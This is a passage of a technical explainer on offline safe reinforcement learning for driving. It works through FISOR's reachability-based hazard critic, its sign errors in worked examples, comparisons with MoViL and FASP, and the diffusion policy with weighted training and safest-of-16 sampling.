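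For their benchmark tests, they set $h$ to $-1$ when the cost was zero and to 25 when it was positive, because the DSRL datasets record costs but no violation function. They chose 25 because the method worked best when its average hazard estimate was near zero, and they could check that average without running the policy. By the definition above, any positive number would give the same feasible region, but this no longer holds when the program has to estimate the values.

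Engineers usually calculate $V_h^*$ on a grid of states, using known equations of motion. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) puts the practical limit for this method at six state variables, where a grid with a hundred points per variable already has a trillion points. MetaDrive describes a state with 261 numbers, and the logs don't include equations of motion.

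### The feasible Bellman operator

Instead of a grid, FISOR uses an update that needs only recorded steps. Zheng and colleagues take it from earlier work on safe control and call it the feasible Bellman operator:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}, \qquad V_h(s') = \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a').$$

The outer maximum takes the worse of the present violation and the worst future one. The minimum over $a'$ is there because the car can choose its safest action in the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$, which they set to 0.99, mixes in a little of the present value of $h$ at every step.

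Without the discount, the update would not determine a unique value. For a car that stays on a safe road, where $h = -1$, the value would only have to satisfy $V = \max\{-1, V\}$, which is true of any number from $-1$ upwards. With the discount, the equation becomes $V = -0.01 + 0.99\max\{-1, V\}$, whose only solution is $-1$. Each application of the operator multiplies the gap between any two sets of estimates by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to the same values from any starting point. These values approach the true $Q_h^*$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

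The minimum over $a'$ is a problem offline because it also covers actions that are not in the dataset. As with the ten unsafe actions earlier, minimizing would tend to select the action with the largest underestimate.

### Expectile regression in both directions

FISOR avoids the search by approximating the minimum over recorded actions only. It trains a separate network $V_h(s)$ with *expectile regression*, which fits a number to data but gives errors on one side more weight than errors on the other. The two losses are

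$$\mathcal{L}_{V_h} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L^{\tau}_{\text{rev}}(Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s))\big], \qquad L^{\tau}_{\text{rev}}(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{I}(u>0)|\,u^2,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{Q_h} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big((1-\gamma)h(s) + \gamma\max\{h(s), V_h(s')\} - Q_h(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of logs, and $\mathbb{I}(u>0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The expectile $\tau$ lies between 0.5 and 1. When a recorded action is more hazardous than the current $V_h(s)$, $u$ is positive and the error gets weight $1-\tau$, while the error for a safer action gets weight $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.9$, errors for safer actions get nine times as much weight, so $V_h(s)$ ends up closer to the value of the least hazardous recorded action than to the average. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V_h(s)$ would be the average, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches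 the minimum.

FISOR trains the reward critic in the opposite direction, using implicit Q-learning, an earlier offline method whose loss has $\mathbb{I}(u<0)$ in place of $\mathbb{I}(u>0)$. This gives more weight to actions with reward values above the current estimate, which moves the estimate towards the maximum. If a state's logs contain two equally common actions with reward values of 10 and 2, the estimate is 9.2. If their hazards are $-1$ and 5, the reversed loss, which uses $\mathbb{I}(u>0)$, gives an estimate of $-0.4$.

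These values do not reach the true maximum of 10 or minimum of $-1$, and the gap grows when the best action is rare. The gap does little harm for reward within a state, because the policy depends mainly on how actions rank, but the program relies on the sign of the hazard value.

### A road, an edge and a crash

A small example shows when the sign is wrong. A car is in one of three states: on the road, at the edge of the road, or crashed. The signal $h$ is $-1$ on the road and at the edge, and 25 in a crash. In the recordings, cars on the road stay there and crashed cars stay crashed, so these two states have values of $-1$ and 25. Some recordings begin at the edge, where the driver either brakes and returns to the road or continues and crashes.

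With $\gamma = 0.99$, the update gives

$$Q_h(\text{edge, brake}) = -0.01 + 0.99 \times (-1) = -1,$$

$$Q_h(\text{edge, continue}) = -0.01 + 0.99 \times 25 = 24.74.$$

Both have the right sign. The edge is feasible, since the car can brake, and its true value is $-1$. Now suppose that only 5 per cent of the recorded drivers at the edge braked. Expectile regression with $\tau = 0.9$ weights each action by its frequency and by its side of the estimate:

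$$V_h(\text{edge}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9 \times (-1) + 0.95 \times 0.1 \times 24.74}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 16.5.$$

So the program classes a feasible state as infeasible by a wide margin. The ninefold weight on braking is too small to offset continuing, which is nineteen times as common and has a value much further from zero. For the estimate to turn negative, braking would have to make up about 73 per cent of the recorded actions at the edge, or about 20 per cent with $\tau = 0.99$. To get the sign right when 5 per cent of drivers brake, $\tau$ would have to be about 0.998. But with $\tau$ that close to 1, $V_h$ follows the lowest estimate among the recorded actions, which tends to be too low.

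The mistake matters little at the edge, because the values of the two actions are still right and the program can identify braking as safer. It does more harm in the states that come before. Suppose a few recorded cars on the road overtook by way of the edge. That action now has a value of about $-0.01 + 0.99 \times 16.5 \approx 16.3$, so the program rejects it as unsafe, even though the car could always have braked afterwards. The estimated feasible region therefore shrinks wherever drivers rarely took the available safe action.

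This illustration assumes a tabular learner, which stores a separate number for every state and action. A neural network's estimate for one state is also affected by data from similar states, which could make it better or worse. Zheng and colleagues did see the same tendency in their simulated vehicle, where a lower $\tau$ produced a smaller feasible region. They consider this acceptable because a region that is too small is unlikely to include dangerous states.

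### Crashes that happen by chance

The error goes the other way when outcomes are random. Suppose that continuing from the edge leads to a crash with probability $p$ and otherwise returns the car to the road. The training target is 24.74 after a crash and $-1$ after a safe return. Squared-error regression fits the average of the targets, so

$$Q_h(\text{edge, continue}) = 24.74\,p - (1-p) = 25.74\,p - 1.$$

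The average hazard is negative whenever $p$ is below about 3.9 per cent, so an action that crashes 3 per cent of the time is classed as safe. A car that took that action once per trip would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one crash in a hundred trips. More data would not help, because the regression is already estimating the average correctly, and the average can be negative even when the worst hazard is 25.

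The value of $h$ in a crash affects both errors, in opposite directions.

| Value of $h$ in a crash | Braking share needed, $\tau = 0.9$ | Braking share needed, $\tau = 0.99$ | Crash probability that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | up to 51% |
| 25 | 73% | 20% | up to 3.9% |
| 100 | 92% | 50% | up to 1.0% |

A larger value makes the program stricter about random crashes but also more likely to reject states with a rare way out. Zheng and colleagues used 25 for the main benchmark and 1 for a separate imitation experiment. In this example, a value of 1 would allow an action that crashes half the time.

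"Hard constraint" therefore describes the problem FISOR is meant to solve, and accurate critics would enforce that constraint if the environment were deterministic. In a random environment, the sign of $Q_h$ limits only an average, so the constraint is closer to a soft one whose tolerance depends on the value assigned to a crash.

### FISOR without reachability

Zheng and colleagues tested how much the hazard estimate contributes by training a version of FISOR that identified the feasible region from estimated cost instead. They ran it on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost limit of 5.

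| Task | Reward, cost-based region | Reward, FISOR | Cost, cost-based region | Cost, FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| BallRun | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| CarRun | −0.33 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| DroneRun | −0.11 | 0.30 | 5.12 | 0.55 |
| AntCircle | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BallCircle | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| CarCircle | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 0.11 |
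| DroneCircle | −0.21 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Both reward and cost are normalised. Using the hazard estimate instead of the cost-based one raised reward on every task, and the average rose from $-0.03$ to 0.39. This is consistent with the cost-based version having classed far too many states as infeasible and therefore not optimising reward in them.

The cost-based version also had a higher cost on six tasks and exceeded the limit on DroneRun and CarCircle, which excess caution doesn't explain. One possible reason is that FISOR rules out hazardous actions completely only in states it classifies as feasible. In other states it only favors less hazardous actions, so wrongly classifying a state as infeasible also removes the stricter rule there. The comparison covers one of the three suites and reports no measure of variation between runs, but the difference in reward is large and consistent.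 This supports using hazard rather than cost to find the region, though it doesn't show that the estimated region is accurate.

### Keeping a rare way out

The edge got the wrong sign because regression blended a common, very bad action with a rare, safe one. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the blend by learning a sequence of sets. The first, $\mathcal{K}_0$, contains every state that doesn't itself break a rule. Each later set keeps only the states from which some action leads back into the set before it:

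$$\mathcal{K}_{k+1} = \mathcal{K}_k \cap \{s : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal{K}_k \text{ with certainty}\}.$$

$\mathcal{K}_k$ therefore contains the states from which the car can avoid violations for at least $k$ more steps. The sets can only shrink as $k$ grows, and Wang and Zhang prove that, under continuity conditions, they shrink to exactly the states from which the car can avoid violations forever.

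Their method, MoViL, learns the sets from logs by training a new classifier in each round. It labels a recorded step 1 if the step involved no violation and ended in the previous set, and 0 otherwise. MoViL then uses the classifier's output to estimate the share of recorded actions in a state that lead into the previous set, and keeps the state if that share is at least 10 per cent. Because the labels are always 0 or 1, the number chosen for a crash no longer matters. In the three-state example, MoViL keeps the edge in the set once 10 per cent of recorded drivers brake, compared with 73 per cent for the tabular version of FISOR.

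With only 5 per cent braking, this threshold would still remove the edge. For such cases, MoViL has a second rule that keeps any recorded state followed by $k$ steps without violations. In the example, one driver who braked and stayed on the road would be enough to keep the edge. The rule protects less when each state consists of 261 numbers, because it covers only the recorded states and the classifier may still reject others close to them. Wang and Zhang added the rule because a wrongly removed state never returns, and removing it makes the states before it look worse in the next round. When they left the rule out on BulletSafetyGym, average cost rose and reward fell.

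They also prove that, if transitions are deterministic, the method finds safe states with enough support in the data. A group of safe states has enough support if, in each state, at least 15 per cent of the behaviour policy's actions lead back into the group. The final set then contains the whole group and no infeasible state, provided the classifier underestimates any share by at most 5 percentage points and overestimates any share by less than 10. The result does not cover safe states that the drivers almost never managed to leave safely.

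Wang and Zhang report that MoViL met a cost limit of 10 on each of 17 DSRL tasks. Its average normalised cost was 0.04 on BulletSafetyGym and 0.03 on MetaDrive, compared with 0.17 and 0.38 for FISOR, and its average reward was higher on both suites. The learned sets account for only part of these results, because MoViL's actions come from a policy that imitates the best low-cost trajectories. On BulletSafetyGym, that policy earned more reward without the safety check, but its cost came close to the limit.

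Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, also keep the rare safe action separate, by scoring each recorded action according to what followed it. Their score is

$$\mathcal{F}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{0 \le t < H} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

which is the worst discounted cost over the next $H$ steps of the recording. They use $\gamma = 0.95$ and label an action unsafe if its score exceeds 0.5. At the edge, continuing scores 0.95 and braking scores zero, as long as the driver stays out of trouble afterwards, and it makes no difference how many others braked.

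But this score measures what the recorded driver went on to do, while $V_h^*$ measures what the best driver could have done. If someone brakes at the edge and then crashes eleven steps later because of an unrelated mistake, braking gets a score of 0.57 and the label "unsafe".

The method, FASP, trains a classifier on these labels and then uses a generative model to produce more state-action pairs. It raises the estimated cost and lowers the estimated reward of pairs that the classifier flags as unsafe or that lie outside the data. This extends the way CPQ treats unfamiliar actions and has a similar gap in its theory. The proof that the estimated cost of these pairs rises above a chosen threshold divides by their probability in the data, which is zero for an action that no driver would take. The policy must keep expected cost within a limit, which is a soft constraint.

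Tao and colleagues report that FASP had an average reward of 0.72 and an average cost of 0.08 over nine tasks, compared with 0.48 and 0.25 for FISOR. Nearly all of FISOR's average cost comes from one task, AntRun, where Tao and colleagues measured a cost of 2.31 and Zheng and colleagues had measured 0.03. That gap suggests that the two groups ran FISOR differently or set different cost limits, so the comparison is weak evidence that FASP is safer.

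### How far ahead the estimate looks

Discounting limits how far ahead a feasibility estimate can detect a crash. In the three-state example, if a crash is unavoidable but still $k$ steps away, the feasible Bellman operator gives the state a value of $26 \times 0.99^k - 1$. This turns negative at $k = 325$, so FISOR's critic would classify the state as feasible if the crash were at least 325 steps away. If $h$ were 1 in a crash, the threshold would be 69 steps. This hardly matters for a car, which can usually stop well within that time, but it could matter for a loaded tanker or a chemical plant, where mistakes take longer to become apparent.

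FASP has a much shorter horizon, which its designers can choose. A violation $t$ steps ahead contributes $0.95^t$ to the score, so a threshold of 0.5 catches violations within 14 steps, counting the present one. Tao and colleagues varied the threshold on three tasks.

| Threshold | Steps covered | Reward, CarCircle | Reward, PointGoal2 | Reward, AntVelocity | Cost, CarCircle | Cost, PointGoal2 | Cost, AntVelocity |
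|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 2.40 | 4.50 | 2.66 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 24 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 32 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

(By their formula, the last threshold should cover 45 steps, not 32.) Looking only one step ahead broke the limit on all three tasks, because by then it is often too late to avoid the violation. Looking further ahead steadily lowered cost, but beyond 14 steps it also greatly reduced reward on two of the tasks. One would expect this from a score based on what the recorded driver did, since a longer window includes more mistakes that a better driver would not have made. The best horizon also differed between tasks. CarCircle was within its limit at six steps, but the other two were not.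 The company would have no simulator in which to find the best horizon.

Wang and Zhang don't discount. The horizon of their estimate is the number of rounds, and they stop training when the set of held-out states stops shrinking. This rule is sensible, although the set could stop shrinking for a while and then start again once the horizon is long enough to include a more distant danger.

### Accuracy near the boundary

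The signal that Zheng and colleagues built from DSRL's costs is the same for an empty road as for a near miss, so it doesn't show the critic how close the car came to a violation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded signal for swerving around an obstacle on a slippery road, where a car can miss the obstacle and still spin. One part of the signal measures the gap between the car and the obstacle, treating both as rectangles, and the other measures how far the car is from losing lateral stability. The paper combines them with a smooth version of the maximum, which is always slightly higher than the true maximum and so errs towards caution.

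They learn the hazard from recordings of a real vehicle driven near its limits, with the same operator and reversed expectile loss as FISOR. The addition is a weight on each sample of

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{|V_h(x)| + \epsilon_w},$$

where $x$ is the vehicle's state and $\epsilon_w$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. States with an estimated hazard near zero count most, because that is where a small error changes the sign. A network has limited capacity, and there is little point in spending it on how bad a hopeless state is.

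However, the weight doesn't correct the estimate in the three-state example. It depends only on the state, so braking and continuing at the edge get the same factor and the estimate stays at 16.5. In a network, the weight could make the error worse, because an edge state with an estimate of 16.5 gets about a sixteenth of the weight of a road state at $-1$. Training then does less to correct the edge state's wrong estimate.

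Jiang and colleagues then use the learned hazard as a cost signal. The cost is zero while the hazard estimate is at or below zero, rises as the estimate increases, and levels off at 1. They train a policy by trial and error, with a limit on its expected total cost. Only the hazard estimate is learned offline, and the constraint on the policy is soft. They report that, in simulation and with a real vehicle on slippery surfaces, the car reached its goal more often, swerved more smoothly and kept larger safety margins than with the comparison methods. These tests assess the whole system, so they don't show how much the weighting contributed.

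### What the newer estimators do about chance

None of these offline estimators fully solves the problem of random crashes. Jiang and colleagues define hazard under the worst possible disturbance, such as a patch of ice at the wrong moment. But their training target uses only the recorded next state, and squared-error regression again averages over the recorded outcomes, so the trained estimate no longer reflects the worst case.

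Wang and Zhang check actions more strictly than states. Before the car acts, two further networks each estimate the probability that the action will avoid a violation and lead into the learned set, and the lower estimate must be at least 0.99. In the three-state example, this check would reject continuing from the edge if doing so caused a crash more than 1 per cent of the time, a stricter limit than FISOR's 3.9 per cent.

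The check can still fail one step earlier. For example, if every action on a blind bend leads to a crash half the time, half of the recorded steps there end well. That is above the 10 per cent threshold, so the bend stays in the learned set. An action that leads reliably to the bend then passes the check with a probability of 1. When the car arrives, no action passes, and it has to take the one with the lowest predicted cost. Their proof excludes this case because it assumes deterministic transitions.

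### Errors on the cautious side

It is worse for an estimate to accept an unsafe state, which may cause a crash, than to reject a safe one, which loses some reward. Wang and Zhang measured both kinds of mistake on a simulated car that moves at constant speed past a single round obstacle. The car has only three state variables, so they could compute the true feasible region on a grid. MoViL and FISOR trained on 200,000 recorded steps, while the third method, FVI, used the equations of motion.

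| Method | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

MoViL is the most accurate overall, but FISOR is the only one that accepted no unsafe states. All of FISOR's errors are like those in the first calculation, where the program rejects a state that has a safe way out. For a hard constraint, MoViL's 0.42 per cent is arguably more worrying. The test also suits FISOR in some ways. The environment is deterministic, so averaging over lucky and unlucky outcomes can't distort its estimates. A car that can no longer avoid the obstacle hits it within about ten steps, far inside the horizon that discounting imposes. The recorded steering was random or at full lock, so sharp evasive turns were more common in the data than they are when people drive.

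Jang and Xiao design their training so that errors fall on the cautious side. They use the opposite sign, with a margin $\ell(x)$ that is positive when state $x$ is safe. The true value $V(x,\tau)$ is the best achievable worst margin over the next $\tau$ seconds (here $\tau$ is a time, not an expectile). They train a network $W(x,\tau)$ to satisfy two conditions:

$$W(x,\tau) \le \ell(x), \qquad \max_u \nabla_x W \cdot f(x,u) - \frac{\partial W}{\partial \tau} \ge 0 \ \text{ wherever } W \ge 0.$$

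The function $f(x,u)$ gives the motion that results from control $u$. The second condition means that the car can always choose a control that keeps $W$ from falling. If $W$ starts at zero or above, it stays there, and the first condition ensures that the actual margin is at least as large as $W$. So every state where $W$ is at least zero is safe, although $W$ may be negative at some safe states.

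The network's structure enforces the first condition, apart from a small smoothing error. For the second, training rewards the network for marking as many states safe as possible and penalises it wherever the inequality fails. It also searches for the worst failures and trains on them again. A penalty can't ensure that the inequality holds everywhere, so Jang and Xiao describe the guarantee as a target for training rather than a property of the finished network. They also prove that the more common approach, which trains a network to satisfy the reachability equation exactly, is biased in the unsafe direction, because a function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere can lie above the true value but never below it.

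They tested the network on a similar simulated car in twelve arrangements of obstacles. In the nine where no more than six obstacles came near the car at once, the network was the only one of seven methods to pass their checks for both wrongly accepted states and collisions. On a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, it also gave a much lower collision rate than the alternatives.

This approach needs the equations of motion because the second condition involves every control $u$, including steering commands that no recorded driver gave. A company with only logs could fit a model of the car's motion to them and train against that. The errors would then be cautious relative to the model, but not necessarily relative to the car's real motion. For the swerve onto the grass verge, the model's prediction would rest on a guess about whether there was a ditch.

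## How does a diffusion policy turn a feasibility estimate into actions?

A hazard critic can rate an action, but the car also needs a policy to propose one. In FISOR, Zheng and colleagues train a policy network by weighted behaviour cloning, as in COptiDICE, but compute the weights from the critics. The network is a *diffusion model*, a type of generative model also used to produce images.

### When the average of two good manoeuvres is a bad one

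Many policy networks output the mean and spread of a Gaussian (a bell curve) and draw the action from it. This works badly if the logs contain several good manoeuvres for the same state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. A Gaussian may average the two into an invalid action.

Suppose a ladder lies in the middle of a wide road. Half the recorded drivers steer left around it ($-1$) and half steer right ($+1$). The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its most likely action is to drive straight into the ladder. About 38 per cent of its actions lie between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, where no driver steered.

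*Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses artificial data, in which the actions form four clusters, to demonstrate the problem. A Gaussian policy put most of its probability where there were no data, and an offline method built on such a policy could not converge on the best cluster. The diffusion policy covered all four clusters, while a conditional variational autoencoder, an older type of generative model, sometimes missed some of them, depending on the random seed.

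Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) show in *IDQL* that the policy implied by a critic trained with expectile regression can have several peaks. In a small test with three groups of actions, a Gaussian misrepresented that policy no matter how strongly they weighted the better actions.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) sets out the training loop in four steps. For a driving policy, the program picks a recorded state $s$ and action $a$, picks a noise level $k$ between 1 and $K$, draws Gaussian noise $z$, and trains a network $z_\theta$ to recover that noise from the mixture:

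$$a_k = m_k a + \sigma_k z, \qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\|z - z_\theta(a_k, s, k)\|^2\big].$$

The designers fix $m_k$ and $\sigma_k$ in advance. As $k$ rises, $m_k$ falls and $\sigma_k$ grows, so $a_1$ is close to the recorded action and $a_K$ is close to pure noise.

To choose an action, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards from $k = K$ to $k = 1$. In the notation used here, the step that Hansen-Estruch and colleagues give is

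$$a_{k-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-b_k}}\left(a_k - \frac{b_k}{\sigma_k}\, z_\theta(a_k, s, k)\right) + \sqrt{b_k}\,\epsilon,$$

where $b_k$ is the variance of the noise that level $k$ adds and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise. Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a little randomness back.

Because the network minimises squared error, it still averages left and right while the noise is heavy, but its estimate moves close to one of them as the noise falls. For a noisy steering value of 0.3, when $m_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are both 0.71, there is a 70 per cent chance that the value came from a driver who steered right, and the best estimate of the clean action is 0.40. When $\sigma_k$ has fallen to 0.3, the chance for the same value is 99.8 per cent and the estimate is 0.997. The sample therefore drifts towards one manoeuvre early on and settles on it by the end. Other samples start from different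 noise and go left.

This flexibility has drawbacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes diffusion policies as harder to tune and says they need more computation to run, because each action takes several passes through the network. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, FISOR took about 18 seconds to complete 1,000 steps with a simulated walking robot, though later generative policies are faster. *Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (2026), which concerns learning by interaction, points out that a more expressive policy class may come closer to the best policy but also be harder to learn from limited samples.

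Diffusion models can also produce outliers, which are actions unlike any in the training data, and a critic might overrate them. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that a simple network generated many outliers and that a larger network with better regularisation produced fewer. FISOR uses their diffusion model, with $K = 5$ noise levels.

### Separate objectives for feasible and infeasible states

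For feasible states, FISOR trains its policy to maximise reward using only actions after which it can still avoid a violation. For infeasible states, such as being close behind a stationary lorry at speed, it trains the policy to make the violation as small as possible, regardless of reward.

The objective uses *advantages*, which compare an action with a reference value for its state. The reward advantage is $A_r(s,a) = Q_r(s,a) - V_r(s)$, and the hazard advantage is $A_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s)$. A negative hazard advantage means that the action is safer than the reference. In each state, the policy solves one of two problems:

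$$V_h(s) \le 0: \quad \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[A_r(s,a)] \quad \text{with } \pi(a \mid s) = 0 \text{ wherever } Q_h(s,a) > 0,$$

$$V_h(s) > 0: \quad \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[-A_h(s,a)].$$

Both problems also keep the divergence limit, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$.

Neither critic needs a policy for its training, so FISOR can train the hazard critic, the reward critic and the policy as three separate supervised problems. This avoids the oscillations of BCQ-Lagrangian. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues adapted an online method that trains a hazard critic, a policy and a multiplier together, and added an imitation term. On BulletSafetyGym, the adapted method had an average normalised cost of 17.13 and an average reward of $-0.08$, against 0.10 and 0.39 for FISOR. The two methods also use different policy networks, so separate training may not explain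 the whole gap.

The drawback of separate training is that the reward critic is trained without accounting for safety, so $Q_r$ includes reward that the car could earn only by doing something dangerous later. Suppose some recorded drivers pulled up close behind a slow lorry and then recklessly overtook it on a blind bend. The reward critic gives pulling up a high value because it could lead to overtaking. FISOR's policy may then pull up behind the lorry, reject the overtake as unsafe, and stay there. The car earns less reward but is no less safe, as long as the hazard critic is right. CPQ, by contrast, removes the value of forbidden next actions while it trains the reward critic.

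### From the objective to a weight on each action

In a feasible state, we can solve the first problem by attaching a multiplier $\mu$ to the divergence limit and a multiplier $\lambda$ to the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. For the permitted actions, this gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a)A_r(a) - \mu\Big(\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - \epsilon\Big) - \lambda\Big(\sum_a \pi(a) - 1\Big).$$

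Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

$$A_r(a) - \mu\Big(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} + 1\Big) - \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(a) \propto \pi_\beta(a)\,\exp\big(A_r(a)/\mu\big).$$

The same steps work in an infeasible state with $-A_h$ in place of $A_r$. In both cases the best policy is the behaviour policy times a weight, $\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,w(s,a)$, where

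$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp(\alpha_r A_r(s,a)) & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) \le 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) > 0, \\ \exp(-\alpha_h A_h(s,a)) & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0. \end{cases}$$

An action that no driver would take has $\pi_\beta = 0$ and so stays at zero whatever its weight.

The constants $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_h$ stand for $1/\mu$ in the two problems. Zheng and colleagues call them temperatures, although a higher value makes the policy more selective. In the derivation, $\epsilon$ would determine their values, which could differ between states. FISOR instead fixes them at 3 and 5 in every state, so it does not enforce a particular limit on the divergence.

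It also caps the exponential weights, at 100 in feasible states and 150 in infeasible ones. The cap of 150 takes effect once an action's hazard is about 1 below the reference value. With a crash valued at 25, an action that lowers the hazard by 1 gets the same weight as one that lowers it by 20.

The formula for infeasible states can also compensate for some classification errors. In the earlier three-state example, only 5 per cent of drivers braked at the edge of the road, and FISOR's estimate of $V_h$ there was 16.5, which wrongly classified the edge as infeasible. Braking has a hazard of $-1$, so its advantage is $-17.5$ and its weight is at the cap of 150. Continuing has an advantage of about 8.2 and a weight of practically zero. The policy therefore brakes almost every time.

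### Training on the weighted logs

FISOR brings the weights into the diffusion model by multiplying each recorded step's loss by its weight:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[w(s,a)\,\|z - z_\theta(a_k, s, k)\|^2\big].$$

A step with a weight of 3 contributes as much to this loss as three copies with a weight of 1. Training is therefore equivalent to fitting an ordinary diffusion model to logs whose actions occur in the proportions of $\pi^*$.

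The main alternative is to train the policy on the unweighted logs and steer its actions during sampling. This is harder because the critics rate finished actions, while steering has to begin when an action is still mostly noise. The rating of a noisy action has to account for all the finished actions it might become. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact form of this intermediate guidance and an objective for training a model to estimate it. FISOR's weighted loss doesn't need this extra model.

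Zheng and colleagues prove that the weighted loss also gives exact guidance, meaning that the trained model samples from $\pi^*$. The proof assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to make the best possible prediction in every state and at every noise level, and sampling that follows the reverse process accurately. The survey *Diffusion Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that the reverse steps are Gaussian only if they are small enough, but FISOR takes only five. Five may be enough in practice, since Hansen-Estruch and colleagues got their best results on standard robot tasks with five steps, although they needed 50 for artificial two-dimensional data.

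The guidance is exact only relative to the weights. If the hazard critic rates a dangerous action as safe, even a perfect diffusion model will reproduce that action as often as the mistaken weight implies.

Weighting a diffusion loss may also work less well than the theorem suggests. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tried it with reward weights and found that it did not help. They cite earlier findings that a highly flexible model can raise the probability of all its training examples regardless of weight. This seems a real risk for driving logs, where almost every state occurs once, with a single action. A network that memorised the logs would reproduce that action whether its weight was 1 or 100. A weight of zero, however, removes the step from training. FISOR may therefore exclude hazardous actions more reliably than it favours higher-weighted actions among the rest.

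Exponential weights also magnify errors in the critics. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* proves that if the error in an advantage estimate is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average uncapped weight is too large by a factor of $\exp(\alpha^2\sigma^2/2)$. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the factor is about 3.1. If rarely tried actions have the noisiest estimates, they will tend to get too much weight.

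The same work introduces FOCAL, which follows the critic's gradient instead of using exponential weights. When its developers put FISOR's capped weights into FOCAL, cost varied more during training on two tasks and exceeded the limit at several points. FISOR had a normalised cost of zero on both tasks in Zheng and colleagues' tests, so the instability may depend on the rest of FOCAL's design.

### Three actions in one state

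Suppose that the drivers took three actions in some feasible state, and that $\alpha_r = 1$.

| Action | Share of drivers | Reward advantage | Hazard | Weight | Share in the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Pull out into a large gap | 0.3 | 1 | −0.2 | 2.72 | 0.58 |
| Pull out into a small gap | 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first two shares are $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ and $0.3 \times 2.72 = 0.815$, each divided by their sum. The small gap has the highest reward, but it is excluded because its hazard is positive.

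Now suppose the critic wrongly estimates the small gap's hazard as $-0.1$. The action's weight rises from 0 to $e^2 = 7.39$, more than either of the others because its reward is high, and the three shares become 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The policy now takes the small gap with a probability of 34 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the drivers took it and the policy never should. Any other negative estimate would have the same effect, because in a feasible state the hazard affects the weight only through its sign.

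### The safest of 16 samples

As a further safeguard against such errors, FISOR draws 16 actions from the diffusion model before each step and takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard. When the small gap is misjudged as $-0.1$, waiting still has the lowest estimate, $-0.5$, and appears at least once among 16 samples 99.5 per cent of the time. The car pulls out into the small gap only if all 16 samples are that action, which has a probability of about one in 27 million.

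If the misjudged hazard is $-0.6$, however, the small gap appears safest, and the car takes it whenever it is sampled.

| Samples drawn | Small gap chosen, hazard misjudged as −0.1 | Small gap chosen, hazard misjudged as −0.6 | Average reward advantage, hazards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 81% | 0.11 |
| 16 | below 0.001% | 99.9% | below 0.001 |

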